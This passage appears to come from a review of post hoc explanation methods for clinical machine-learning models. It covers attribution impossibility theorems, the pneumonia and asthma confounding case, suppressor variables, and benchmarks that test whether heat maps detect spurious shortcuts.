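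Text can also leave out inputs. The explanations in *NEURON* (2026) covered inputs that accounted for 94% of the SHAP total, and they scored higher than the raw SHAP values on criteria meant to reflect human needs (0.81 against 0.56). Coverage does not show whether the text described each effect correctly. A sentence may even describe a gap in the records. In the data that Ahmed and colleagues used, exercise habits were unclear or missing for 60% of visits, so the team recorded separately whether staff had documented these habits.

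*MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) applies the same restriction to chest X-rays. A classifier scores 14 findings, and Grad-CAM locates each positive one. The software converts the centre of the highlighted area into a region name from a 3 × 3 grid. The language model receives only the findings, probabilities and region names, not the image, so a reader can check every finding in the report against the classifier's scores. The hosted version of MIRROR uses a single model that reads the image directly. One of its reports gave a ratio of heart width to chest width that no part of the system had measured.

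The restricted version still depends on its classifier. At the standard threshold of 50%, the classifier never reported 11 of the 14 findings in 12,000 test images. One of the 11 was an enlarged heart, although about 320 of the images were labelled as showing one. MIRROR's reports list findings below the threshold as negative, so a report on any of those images would accurately reflect the classifier's output but wrongly suggest that the heart was normal-sized.

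## What proofs and arguments say an explanation can establish

A doctor who sees a bar showing that lactate adds 25 points to a patient's risk might infer that the score would fall if the lactate fell, that the model has found something true about the disease, or that treating the patient's circulation will help. Mathematical proofs limit what the doctor can infer about the score from the bar. Inferences about the patient depend on medical facts that no analysis of the model can supply. Researchers disagree about whether clinicians should see such explanations at all.

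### Attributions that do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that some of the most popular attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, two of the properties that single out the Shapley value. A method is complete, or efficient, if its contributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline.

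The theorem therefore covers SHAP. It also covers Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's rate of change along a straight path from a baseline input to the patient's data. It doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's contributions don't have to add up to the prediction.

The theorem also requires that the models come from a class flexible enough to behave one way close to the patient and another way further away, a condition neural networks easily meet. It concerns questions about what happens when an input changes, such as whether the predicted risk would rise if the lactate were slightly higher, or whether the output ignores a suspicious input in cases close to this patient's.

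Two invented models that use only lactate show why an attribution may not help. The patient has a lactate of 4, and everyone in the baseline group has a lactate of 2.

| Lactate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (reference patients) | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 (this patient) | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |

Lactate gets +20 points in both models, because completeness fixes its contribution at 30 minus 10. SHAP doesn't use the models' outputs for lactate values of 3 or 5. Integrated Gradients passes through 3, but in model B the steep rise and later fall still add up to +20. Yet raising the lactate to 5 adds 10 points in model A and subtracts 10 in model B.

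The two plots are identical, so any rule for reading them must answer the same way for both models. If the rule answers "the risk would rise" with probability p, it is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip. The general proof also relies on models that share an explanation but behave differently near the patient.

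The theorem shows that these methods can fail in this way, but not that they do so for most clinical models. Model B looks medically odd, and a developer can exclude it by building a model whose risk never falls as lactate rises. But then the answer comes from the constraint, and the bar adds nothing to it. Without a constraint, bumps of this kind are quite possible, especially where the training data contain few patients.

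Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They report that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. In the example, a single run with a lactate of 5 shows whether the alarm would stop. Estimating how often it would stop if several measurements varied within a plausible range requires a random sample of altered copies. A thousand copies would give that proportion to within about three percentage points.

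The user has to specify how large a change to consider and which other inputs should change with it. Someone must also have permission to run the model on invented values. The reader of a SHAP plot doesn't have to make these decisions because the software has already made a choice, often one the reader doesn't know about.

### Desirable properties that conflict

Other theorems show that no method can have certain combinations of properties. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no single attribution method can always show a person how to obtain a different decision and also remain stable when the input changes slightly.

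Suppose a model flags only drug doses between 10 and 20 mg, and doctors may change the dose by up to 6 mg. At 11 mg they can clear the flag only by lowering the dose, and at 19 mg only by raising it. If the attribution changes gradually from "lower" to "raise", it must be zero at some dose in between. At that dose it indicates neither direction, although a permitted change would clear the flag. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. One solution is to return a set of attributions, which can include both directions.

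Rankings face a different conflict when two inputs carry nearly the same information, as haemoglobin and haematocrit do. Both measure red blood cells and rise and fall together, so one trained model may rely on haemoglobin and a retrained one on haematocrit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. A ranking that orders the two inputs must either change with retraining or be wrong about at least one of the models, so the remaining option is to leave them tied. A computer checked the mathematics, which comprises 305 theorems. The paper proposes averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, but the average describes the ensemble, and a hospital usually runs one model.

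Even simple models can cause trouble. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate contributions for each input can't describe some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. The lactate and blood pressure model has a related difficulty, which disappears once the pair of signs has its own figure. *Sum-of-Parts* likewise proposes assigning contributions to groups of inputs.

An outsider may also be unable to tell whether the explanations are genuine. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who can request predictions and their explanations and check whether they are consistent with one another. It derives bounds on how many requests the auditor needs, and the number can be prohibitively large for models with many inputs. A hospital is in the auditor's position when a vendor gives it only a score and a list of reasons.

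### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Eric Günther and colleagues take a more general approach, asking how far an explanation narrows down what the model might be. The user starts with a class F of possible models, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Seeing the patient's prediction leaves F_predict, the set of models in F that give that prediction. Seeing the explanation as well leaves F_explain, the set of models in F_predict that also share the explanation.

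If the explanation rules out nothing, so that the two sets are the same, it is trivial. To be informative, it must meet a stricter condition:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

To calculate the complexity of a set of functions, one draws n patients at random, gives each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and finds the function in the set whose outputs best match the labels. The complexity is the average match over many draws. When outputs run from −1 to 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set with a single function has a complexity of 0.

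An "explanation" that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but trivial, so faithfulness alone is too low a standard. The gradient of a linear model, together with one prediction, identifies the model exactly. But a gradient gives almost no information about a decision tree, because the tree's output is flat except where it switches branches. The gradient is not trivial, since it rules out trees that switch exactly at this patient's values, but the remaining set of trees is just as flexible as before.

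The main results follow the same pattern for very different methods.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or a nearly linear one with tiny ripples | Linear, or a function whose gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP with independent filling | A tree of unlimited depth, or a sum of such trees with one input each | A tree of limited depth |
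| Some altered copy with a different decision | A tree of unlimited depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| The nearest altered copy with a different decision | (remains informative in the cases above) | Any of these |

The SHAP result is the least obvious because SHAP tests the model on many altered copies of the patient that differ greatly from the original. Each copy keeps at least one of the patient's exact values, and the only other thing that affects the SHAP values is the average prediction. As with rules that have exceptions, a deep enough tree can isolate other patients in tiny branches, without changing its predictions for the altered copies or the average. The user therefore learns nothing dependable about how the model treats anyone else.

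This proof assumes continuous measurements, for which two patients never share exactly the same value. Real records also contain entries that many patients share, such as sex or a history of diabetes. In a related case, the model is known to be constant within each cell of a fixed grid. SHAP is then informative, but this is guaranteed only with at least kᵈ − 1 patients, where d is the number of inputs and k is the number of ranges for each. With ten inputs and four ranges, that is more than a million patients. If two inputs always agree in real patients, SHAP can become uninformative even on a grid, because its values then depend partly on cells that contain no patients.

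Günther and colleagues describe two ways to make explanations more useful. The developer can guarantee that the model is simple, for example by stating the depth of its trees. Alternatively, the explanation can come with a guarantee about a whole region. For gradients, it is enough to state a radius r and a limit δ such that, for any two inputs x and y within r of the patient,

‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ δ‖x − y‖

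where E is the explanation. A guaranteed nearest counterfactual works for a similar reason. If the smallest change that switches off an alarm has size 0.5, then every case closer than 0.5 to this patient also sets off the alarm. Practical tools usually search for some nearby copy with a different decision and can't promise that it is the nearest, so they don't support this conclusion.

Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations in their current form are hard to justify for auditing, regulation and high-risk uses, and they mention the European Union's AI Act. This conclusion goes further than the proofs. Every deployed model has a limited size, so explanations of it may well be informative in the strict sense, though the framework does not yet measure how informative. Passing the test also shows little, because any reduction in flexibility counts. Informative explanations can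 still mislead. Létoffé and colleagues describe regression models whose SHAP scores are misleading even though the models' output changes at a limited rate. It is reasonable to demand that vendors state what they can guarantee about the model, which is easy for the depth of a decision tree and much harder for the smoothness of an image network.

### From the explanation to the patient

All these theorems are about whether an explanation describes the model. A clinician who wants to treat a patient on the strength of an explanation needs four things to be true:

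1. The explanation matches the model.
2. The model matches an association in the data, and the association also holds where the hospital will use the model.
3. The association reflects a cause.
4. Acting on the cause helps the patient.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of a break in this chain. It comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

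Another group of models in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The data did show this pattern, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Sending these patients home because a model rated them low risk would have deprived them of the care that had lowered their risk.

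Suppose, using invented figures, that 11% of all patients die, while patients with asthma die in 6% of cases with intensive care and would die in 20% without it. A model trained on the records learns to predict a 6% risk for patients with asthma. An explanation that lists asthma as lowering the risk by 5 percentage points is correct about the model, so step 1 holds. Step 2 also holds, because the association is in the records and will reappear in new ones as long as hospitals treat asthma patients the same way. Step 3 fails because intensive care, not asthma, caused the lower death rate. A doctor who relied on the explanation to send a patient with asthma home would expose them to a 20% risk of death.

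Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that the same model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before anyone bases treatment decisions on it.

The project team knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they decided not to use the neural networks because they worried about similar problems they had not found. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective without anyone noticing. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct that by changing the weight.

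Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a readable model of the form

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g converts the risk to log-odds, each fⱼ is a curve for one input and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of inputs. Because the model is a sum of these pieces, a doctor can see the full effect of every curve. The model showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspected that these patterns had the same cause as the asthma one.

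Other curves reflected how staff kept the records. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with no entry for urea, a blood marker of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. The heart-rate curve was meaningless between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because someone had coded all such readings as 0. An attribution score for heart rate would not have revealed this.

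Step 4 can fail even if the model has found a real cause. Older people are more likely to die of pneumonia, but doctors cannot change a patient's age. Low blood pressure may harm a patient, but a drug that raises it may do more harm. Clinical trials are needed to find out whether an intervention helps, because neither the model nor its explanation contains that information.

### If both the model and the explanation were perfect

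*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that better methods can't close these gaps through accuracy and faithfulness alone. A model is accurate if its outputs match what happens to patients, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither requirement refers to how the disease works, so meeting both perfectly doesn't establish how it works. The paper sets out this argument in three cases.

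The easiest shortcut to detect is one that works only in the training data. Oh and Jin cite networks for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays, which relied partly on the letters that mark left and right on the film. The positive and negative films had come from different sources, so the markers predicted the label. At new hospitals the networks lost about half of their performance. The heat maps had correctly highlighted the markers, but in the same colours as the lungs, so only someone who knew how to read an X-ray and where the films came from could tell that the markers were a shortcut.

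In the second case, the shortcut works everywhere. Sick patients might lie differently on the table from healthy ones at every hospital that supplies data. A model that relies on posture and a model that detects the disease would then make identical predictions, and testing at more hospitals could not tell them apart. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would. If no such patient appears, researchers have to create the test, for example by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the posture. They could also look for a ward that positions everyone identically.

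In the final case, which involves no shortcut, two models are right about every possible patient, but only one reaches its answers by steps that correspond to the disease. A researcher with a faithful explanation of that model would believe something true about the disease. She would have had exactly the same grounds for believing the explanation of the other model, which would be false of the disease. Oh and Jin don't count her belief as knowledge because it would be true by luck.

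Oh and Jin accept that if a developer forced a model to follow known causal steps, a faithful explanation of the model might describe the disease, but only because the developer had built that knowledge in. The explanation would still not describe the details of each step in the disease, because the model could carry it out in its own way.

The argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms, and Oh and Jin apply it only to those. They agree that an accurate model can justify a prediction even if nobody knows how the model works. They also think explanations can suggest hypotheses, if prior theory, comparable systems or an experiment gives independent reason to take them seriously. Medicine has plenty of such outside knowledge. In the posture example, accuracy tests can't tell the two models apart, but a faithful explanation could show that one of them relies on posture, and any radiologist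 would know that posture is not a feature of pneumonia. An explanation is much less useful when doctors don't already know which features belong to the disease, as with a new pattern in a retinal scan.

### The dispute over showing explanations to clinicians

Critics of post hoc explanations in medicine agree on the problem but recommend different solutions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and could replace it.

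In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that such explanations give users only "ersatz understanding". Users feel that they understand the model when they have only seen a rationalisation of its output. The explanations can also change sharply after a tiny change to the input, and people tend to turn them into stories that fit what they already believe. The authors would still accept a black box in many cases, such as software that recognises more than 15 heart-rhythm disorders, where they think accuracy matters more than understanding. They make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a hospital used predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would prefer a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people are entitled to know the rules in advance.

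Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also doubt that current explanation methods can justify individual decisions, and favour thorough validation of the model instead (*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, 2021).

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that critics expect too much. Doctors' explanations of their own judgements often don't match how they reached those judgements, yet colleagues rely on the explanations anyway. Scientific models are also useful despite being literally false. They argue that an explanation should be judged by whether it gives users a practical understanding of the system and helps them decide. They cite a study in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change, and a chest X-ray trial in which radiologists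 performed better with heat maps.

Rudin's argument proves less than it seems to, because it assumes that an explanation tries to reproduce the entire model. The statement "If the lactate were normal, the output would be 20%" is exactly true of the two-sign model but describes only a small part of it. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being wrong. The danger is that a reader may use a correct answer to one question as the answer to another, for example by reading the lactate bar as the amount the output would drop if the lactate were normal.

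LIME and SHAP run the model itself, and when SHAP fills in the inputs it leaves out independently of those it keeps, it always gives zero to an input the model doesn't use. So the critics also go too far when they suggest, in Hatherley and colleagues' summary, that any match between explanation and model is a matter of chance.

The comparison with human experts is weaker than it first appears. A radiologist who says "pneumonia, because of this opacity" may be wrong about their own reasoning, but they have also made a claim about the film that a colleague can check. A heat map over the opacity only marks a place that affected the output, and the reader supplies the medical reason. Software is easier to test than a radiologist in one respect, because a user can change one detail of the case and run it again as often as they like. Babic and colleagues recommend letting people do this, which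 is close to the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues.

The defence also relies on users being able to predict the model's behaviour, which is the ability the impossibility theorem concerns. The two are compatible, because a study can show that explanations helped people learn to predict a particular model even though the theorem rules out a general guarantee for flexible models. A hospital would therefore need evidence about its own software.

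### Whether an explanation can justify a decision

Hatherley and colleagues concede that an explanation doesn't justify the model's output, but argue that it can help a clinician justify the decision to follow it. They would combine the explanation with information about who built the system, what data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. Most of that information would support the decision just as well without a heat map, so it is unclear what the map adds.

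An explanation adds evidence that a model is right only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80% of films, and a reassuring heat map appears on 90% of the films it gets right. If such maps also appear on 90% of the films it gets wrong, seeing one leaves the probability that the model is right at 80%. If they appear on only 45% of the wrong ones, the probability rises to about 89%. So a map can be useful without faithfully describing the model's computation, as Hatherley and colleagues maintain. Critics are right that looking reasonable is not enough, and they point to a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. Experiments are needed to show whether reassuring maps are less common when a model is wrong, and the answer may differ between products.

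Readable models avoid the uncertainty at step 1, since the explanation is the model. They need not be less accurate on tabular data. In the pneumonia study, Caruana and colleagues' model ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.9% for boosted trees and 84.6% for a random forest. On a much larger task, predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days, a model of the same type was about as accurate as boosted trees. However, it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read. The researchers showed the six largest terms for each patient and acknowledged that these were not a complete explanation. Babic and colleagues note that simpler models may lose more accuracy on images and genetic data.

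Readability also does not help with steps 3 and 4. Caruana and colleagues write that their model is not causal, and it learned the asthma pattern like all the others. But because the model was readable, its developers could see the whole effect of asthma in one place and remove it. With a network, a small bar for asthma would not have proved that the effect was small for every patient, and if the developers had deleted the asthma input, the network might still have recovered it from related entries such as wheezing.

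Validation on past records would also have missed the danger in the asthma pattern, because the patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. The model that performed best on held-out patients still contained the pattern. A clinical trial that used the predictions to decide who went home could have exposed the problem, but only by harming patients with asthma, and only if enough of them took part. The 1990s team had been planning a trial, and they discovered the danger beforehand by reading a rule.

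## Tests in which the correct explanation is known

Researchers don't know a typical black box's real reasons, so they also test explanation methods on cases where the correct explanation is known. They may choose a model that people can read, or plant a signal in the training data. Then they run the method as if the model were a black box and measure how much its explanation differs from the correct one. The score is only meaningful if readers know whether the correct explanation describes the model or the data, because the two can differ.

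### Readable models as answer keys

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested KernelSHAP and LIME on a model that identifies people who have had a heart attack. The data came from 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds together readable curves for single inputs and maps for pairs of inputs, like the model Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia records. It was about as accurate as the best of nine other models, and the team could read the overall importance of each input directly from it.

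To compare this ranking with the estimated ones, the team used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. The main version of the model had 37 inputs, which form 666 pairs. About 43 of those pairs would be in the wrong order at a tau of 0.87, and about 125 at 0.63.

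KernelSHAP's agreement with the true ranking rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500, while LIME's levelled off near 0.63 as samples were added. LIME's ten highest-ranked inputs had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true top ten (the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one). This means LIME found about six of the ten strongest inputs and missed about four, although the paper describes it as getting roughly half of them wrong.

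These figures describe global rankings, not explanations for single patients. The "samples" are probably respondents whose explanations the team averaged, since the same scale runs to 10,000 for TreeSHAP, which doesn't need to sample altered copies. Averaging can hide individual errors, so a tau of 0.87 doesn't show that any one respondent's explanation was nearly right. A readable model of this kind gives the exact contributions for each person, so it could also be used to test individual explanations.

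Some of the disagreement may not come from errors in the explanations. SHAP divides the effect of a pair of inputs between them, while the readable model has separate terms for pairs. The team coded categories such as smoking status as whole numbers for LIME, which may have put it at a disadvantage. TreeSHAP reached only 0.884, but the team ran it on a different model, a set of boosted trees, and compared the result with the readable model's ranking. The gap may reflect a difference between the two models rather than an error in TreeSHAP's explanation.

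The audit also found a defect that a perfect explanation could leave unnoticed. All ten models ranked a respondent who had had a heart attack above one who had not about 89% of the time. When the team removed two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, that figure fell by about five percentage points for every model. People often receive that diagnosis or scan because doctors already know of or suspect heart disease, so these inputs are of little use for screening. An explanation that listed the earlier diagnosis as a leading reason would be faithful and look medically sensible.

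### Useful inputs with no link to the disease

When researchers plant a signal in artificial data, an explanation method sometimes highlights an input that has no connection with the disease. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a glucose test on people who may have eaten breakfast. Apart from random variation, the reading is 85 mg/dl, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the person has diabetes. People with diabetes eat the same breakfasts as everyone else, so knowing only what someone ate does not help diagnose them.

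Suppose a patient with diabetes skips breakfast and has a reading of 125. A patient without diabetes who eats 100 g of carbohydrate also has a reading of 125. The reading is a mixture of disease signal and noise from the meal, while the breakfast entry records only the noise. A good model subtracts the noise:

score = glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrate − 85

The score is 40 for everyone with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. Breakfast is a suppressor variable, an input that improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

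Now suppose that 15% of patients have diabetes and the average breakfast contains 60 g of carbohydrate. The average reading is then 115 and the average score is 6. For the patient who skipped breakfast, SHAP with independent filling assigns +10 to glucose and +24 to breakfast, which together account for the rise from the average score of 6 to this patient's 40. A doctor could easily conclude from the plot that an empty stomach is the main sign of this patient's diabetes.

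Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case for two measurements. The first contains the disease signal plus noise, and the second contains only noise. The best linear model gives them the weights

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two measurements, c is the correlation between the two noises and α is a scaling constant. The suppressor's weight is therefore zero only if the noises are uncorrelated, and it can be more than twice the weight of the informative measurement. The size of the weight depends partly on the units. In this two-measurement model, the suppressor's SHAP bars are smaller on average than those of the informative measurement, but the order can reverse for an individual, as it did for the patient who skipped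 breakfast.

SHAP gives the suppressor credit with either independent or conditional filling. LIME does too, because its coefficients approximately follow the model's weights. The smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision also includes a change to the suppressor. The suppressor even scores as important on some common tests of faithfulness, which remove an input and measure how much worse the model performs.

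Several methods that use the statistics of the training data give the suppressor an importance of exactly zero. One calculates the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the breakfast example, this covariance is zero for carbohydrate because the score is 40 or 0 whatever the patient ate.

Tests on artificial data agree with the formulas. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly when the data contained suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the tests to image tasks that a linear model cannot solve. The images contained four-block shapes on a noisy background, and the methods often highlighted background pixels correlated with the shape. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for running such benchmarks, reports the same weakness.

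### Whether the explanation is wrong about the model

SHAP is arguably right about the breakfast model. Changing the entry from 0 to 100 g would lower the score by 40, so the output does depend on that entry. If a clerk had entered the wrong breakfast and set off an alarm, an explanation that gave breakfast a value of zero would hide the cause. In Chen and colleagues' terms, these benchmarks test whether an explanation is true to the data, and a method can fail them by being true to the model.

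Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, answer that this kind of truth isn't enough for the ways people want to use explanations. Developers want to find faults in a model, researchers want to discover markers of disease, and doctors want to know what to treat. According to the paper, all these uses assume that an input marked as important is statistically associated with the outcome. The paper calls this requirement the statistical association property.

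Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model may adjust the reading for age. A doctor who sees age in the explanation might wrongly infer that older people are more likely to have the disease, or might know that they aren't and reject a sound model. Readable models have the same problem, because a reader can misinterpret the suppressor's weight in the formula.

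The benchmarks use the wrong standard of correctness for testing faithfulness, because the breakfast model does depend on breakfast. They are, however, good evidence that an input with a large bar is not necessarily a sign of the disease.

Importance also can't be defined by association with the outcome alone. Suppose a disease occurs only in people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant is present in half the population, independently of the other. Neither variant by itself is associated with the disease, although together they determine it. Martin and Haufe accept that judging inputs one at a time misses such combinations. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, evaluates each input as if someone had set the values of the others. It assigns breakfast zero importance and can still detect combinations, but it requires a correct diagram of what causes what.

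Another weakness of planted signals as a test of faithfulness is that a network trained on the data may not use the planted signal (*AttributionLab*, 2023). *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the importance scores derived from the data disagreed with how the trained network made its decisions. In such a case, a faithful explanation would be marked down because the network did not learn what the researchers intended.

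One solution is to build the model by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each artificial dataset with a perfectly accurate handmade model that shows one simple kind of behaviour, much as software engineers test one function at a time. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also bases its correct explanations on the behaviour of the model under test. It found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods, so the choice of what counts as the correct explanation does not account for all the failures.

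### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of test to medical images in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*. They took MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions resembled white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become more common with age and in some forms of dementia. Each slice contained either only round lesions or only irregular ones, and networks learned to tell the two kinds of slice apart.

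The team knew exactly which pixels belonged to lesions and scored each heat map by its precision:

precision = lesion pixels among the n brightest pixels of the map / n

Here n is the number of lesion pixels in the slice. If the lesions cover 400 pixels and 300 of the map's 400 brightest pixels fall inside them, the precision is 0.75.

Most of the networks classified more than 90% of the slices correctly, but a correct classification did not guarantee a good map. On 2,371 slices that all the networks classified correctly, the methods still differed greatly in precision, and maps from the same method ranged from very good to very poor.

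The networks' earlier training also affected their heat maps. Some had first learned to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and others to distinguish male from female brains. Those trained on photographs classified lesions more accurately, but among networks of similar accuracy, those trained on brains had better heat maps. A developer who chose the most accurate network could therefore end up with worse explanations.

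The maps generally missed some of the lesions, but this may not always be a fault, because every lesion in a slice had the same shape and a network could base its output on one and ignore the rest. A faithful map would then highlight only that lesion and receive a low score. Precision is therefore a better test of whether a map finds all the visible evidence than of whether it shows what the network used.

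Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the task has no medical purpose, and they tested only one network design. They chose artificial lesions because experts who mark real scans can make mistakes or overlook patterns that a network has found. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same benchmark to study how to reduce the importance that explanations assign to suppressors.

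### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one experiment they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In others they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background.

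The team established the correct explanation by testing each network's behaviour, rather than assuming that it had learned these shortcuts. They took images that a network had placed in other classes, added the tag and counted how many moved to the linked class. A network counted as flawed if more than 85% moved, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for any class or planted signal.

They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

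| What the team compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a film with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a film with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound networks' maps of a film without the tag | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

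The methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, so they could help confirm an existing suspicion. But they also highlighted it considerably when the network ignored it, which makes a highlighted tag only weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

Films without the tag represent the case where the user doesn't know that the tag matters. Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for the flawed and sound networks, so its maps would not alert the user. The other methods' maps differed more, but a hospital normally has no sound copy of its network to compare, so the user would have to recognise from one set of maps that something was wrong.

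Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Participants who were not warned about shortcuts gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations made these participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the model.

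Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, TCAV was the only type of explanation that led to a median below 3, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user names, so it can test for a hospital tag only if someone thinks of the tag first. The study doesn't show how clinicians would judge medical images.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. The weak similarity between some of the maps in the table is compatible with this view, since the maps contained differences that software might detect even if a person could not interpret them.

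### Later experiments on shortcuts

A heat map can't show a shortcut that is missing from the image being explained. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to associate a planted patch with sheep and then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch in a misclassified image, but the researchers found it by tracing the error back to the training images and identifying the pixels that had influenced the network. A hospital would need access to the training data to do the same.

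Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied why methods raise false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third it appeared on none.

Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. They ranked a dog above a cat 92% of the time when the watermark followed the same pattern in the test images, but only 79% of the time when it was equally common on both animals. Networks trained with the watermark on half of the images of each animal ranked the dog higher about 89% of the time in both tests.

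Five heat-map methods nevertheless produced almost the same results for these two groups of networks. All five gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average importance. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Between the two groups trained with watermarks, whether the network had learned the shortcut explained only 2 to 3%.

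Some of the credit given to the watermark may be correct, because a network can use the watermarked pixels as a suppressor to help recognise the animal underneath. Still, a developer looking for shortcuts could use the maps to tell the two groups apart in almost no cases. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, some methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more, although the pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion.

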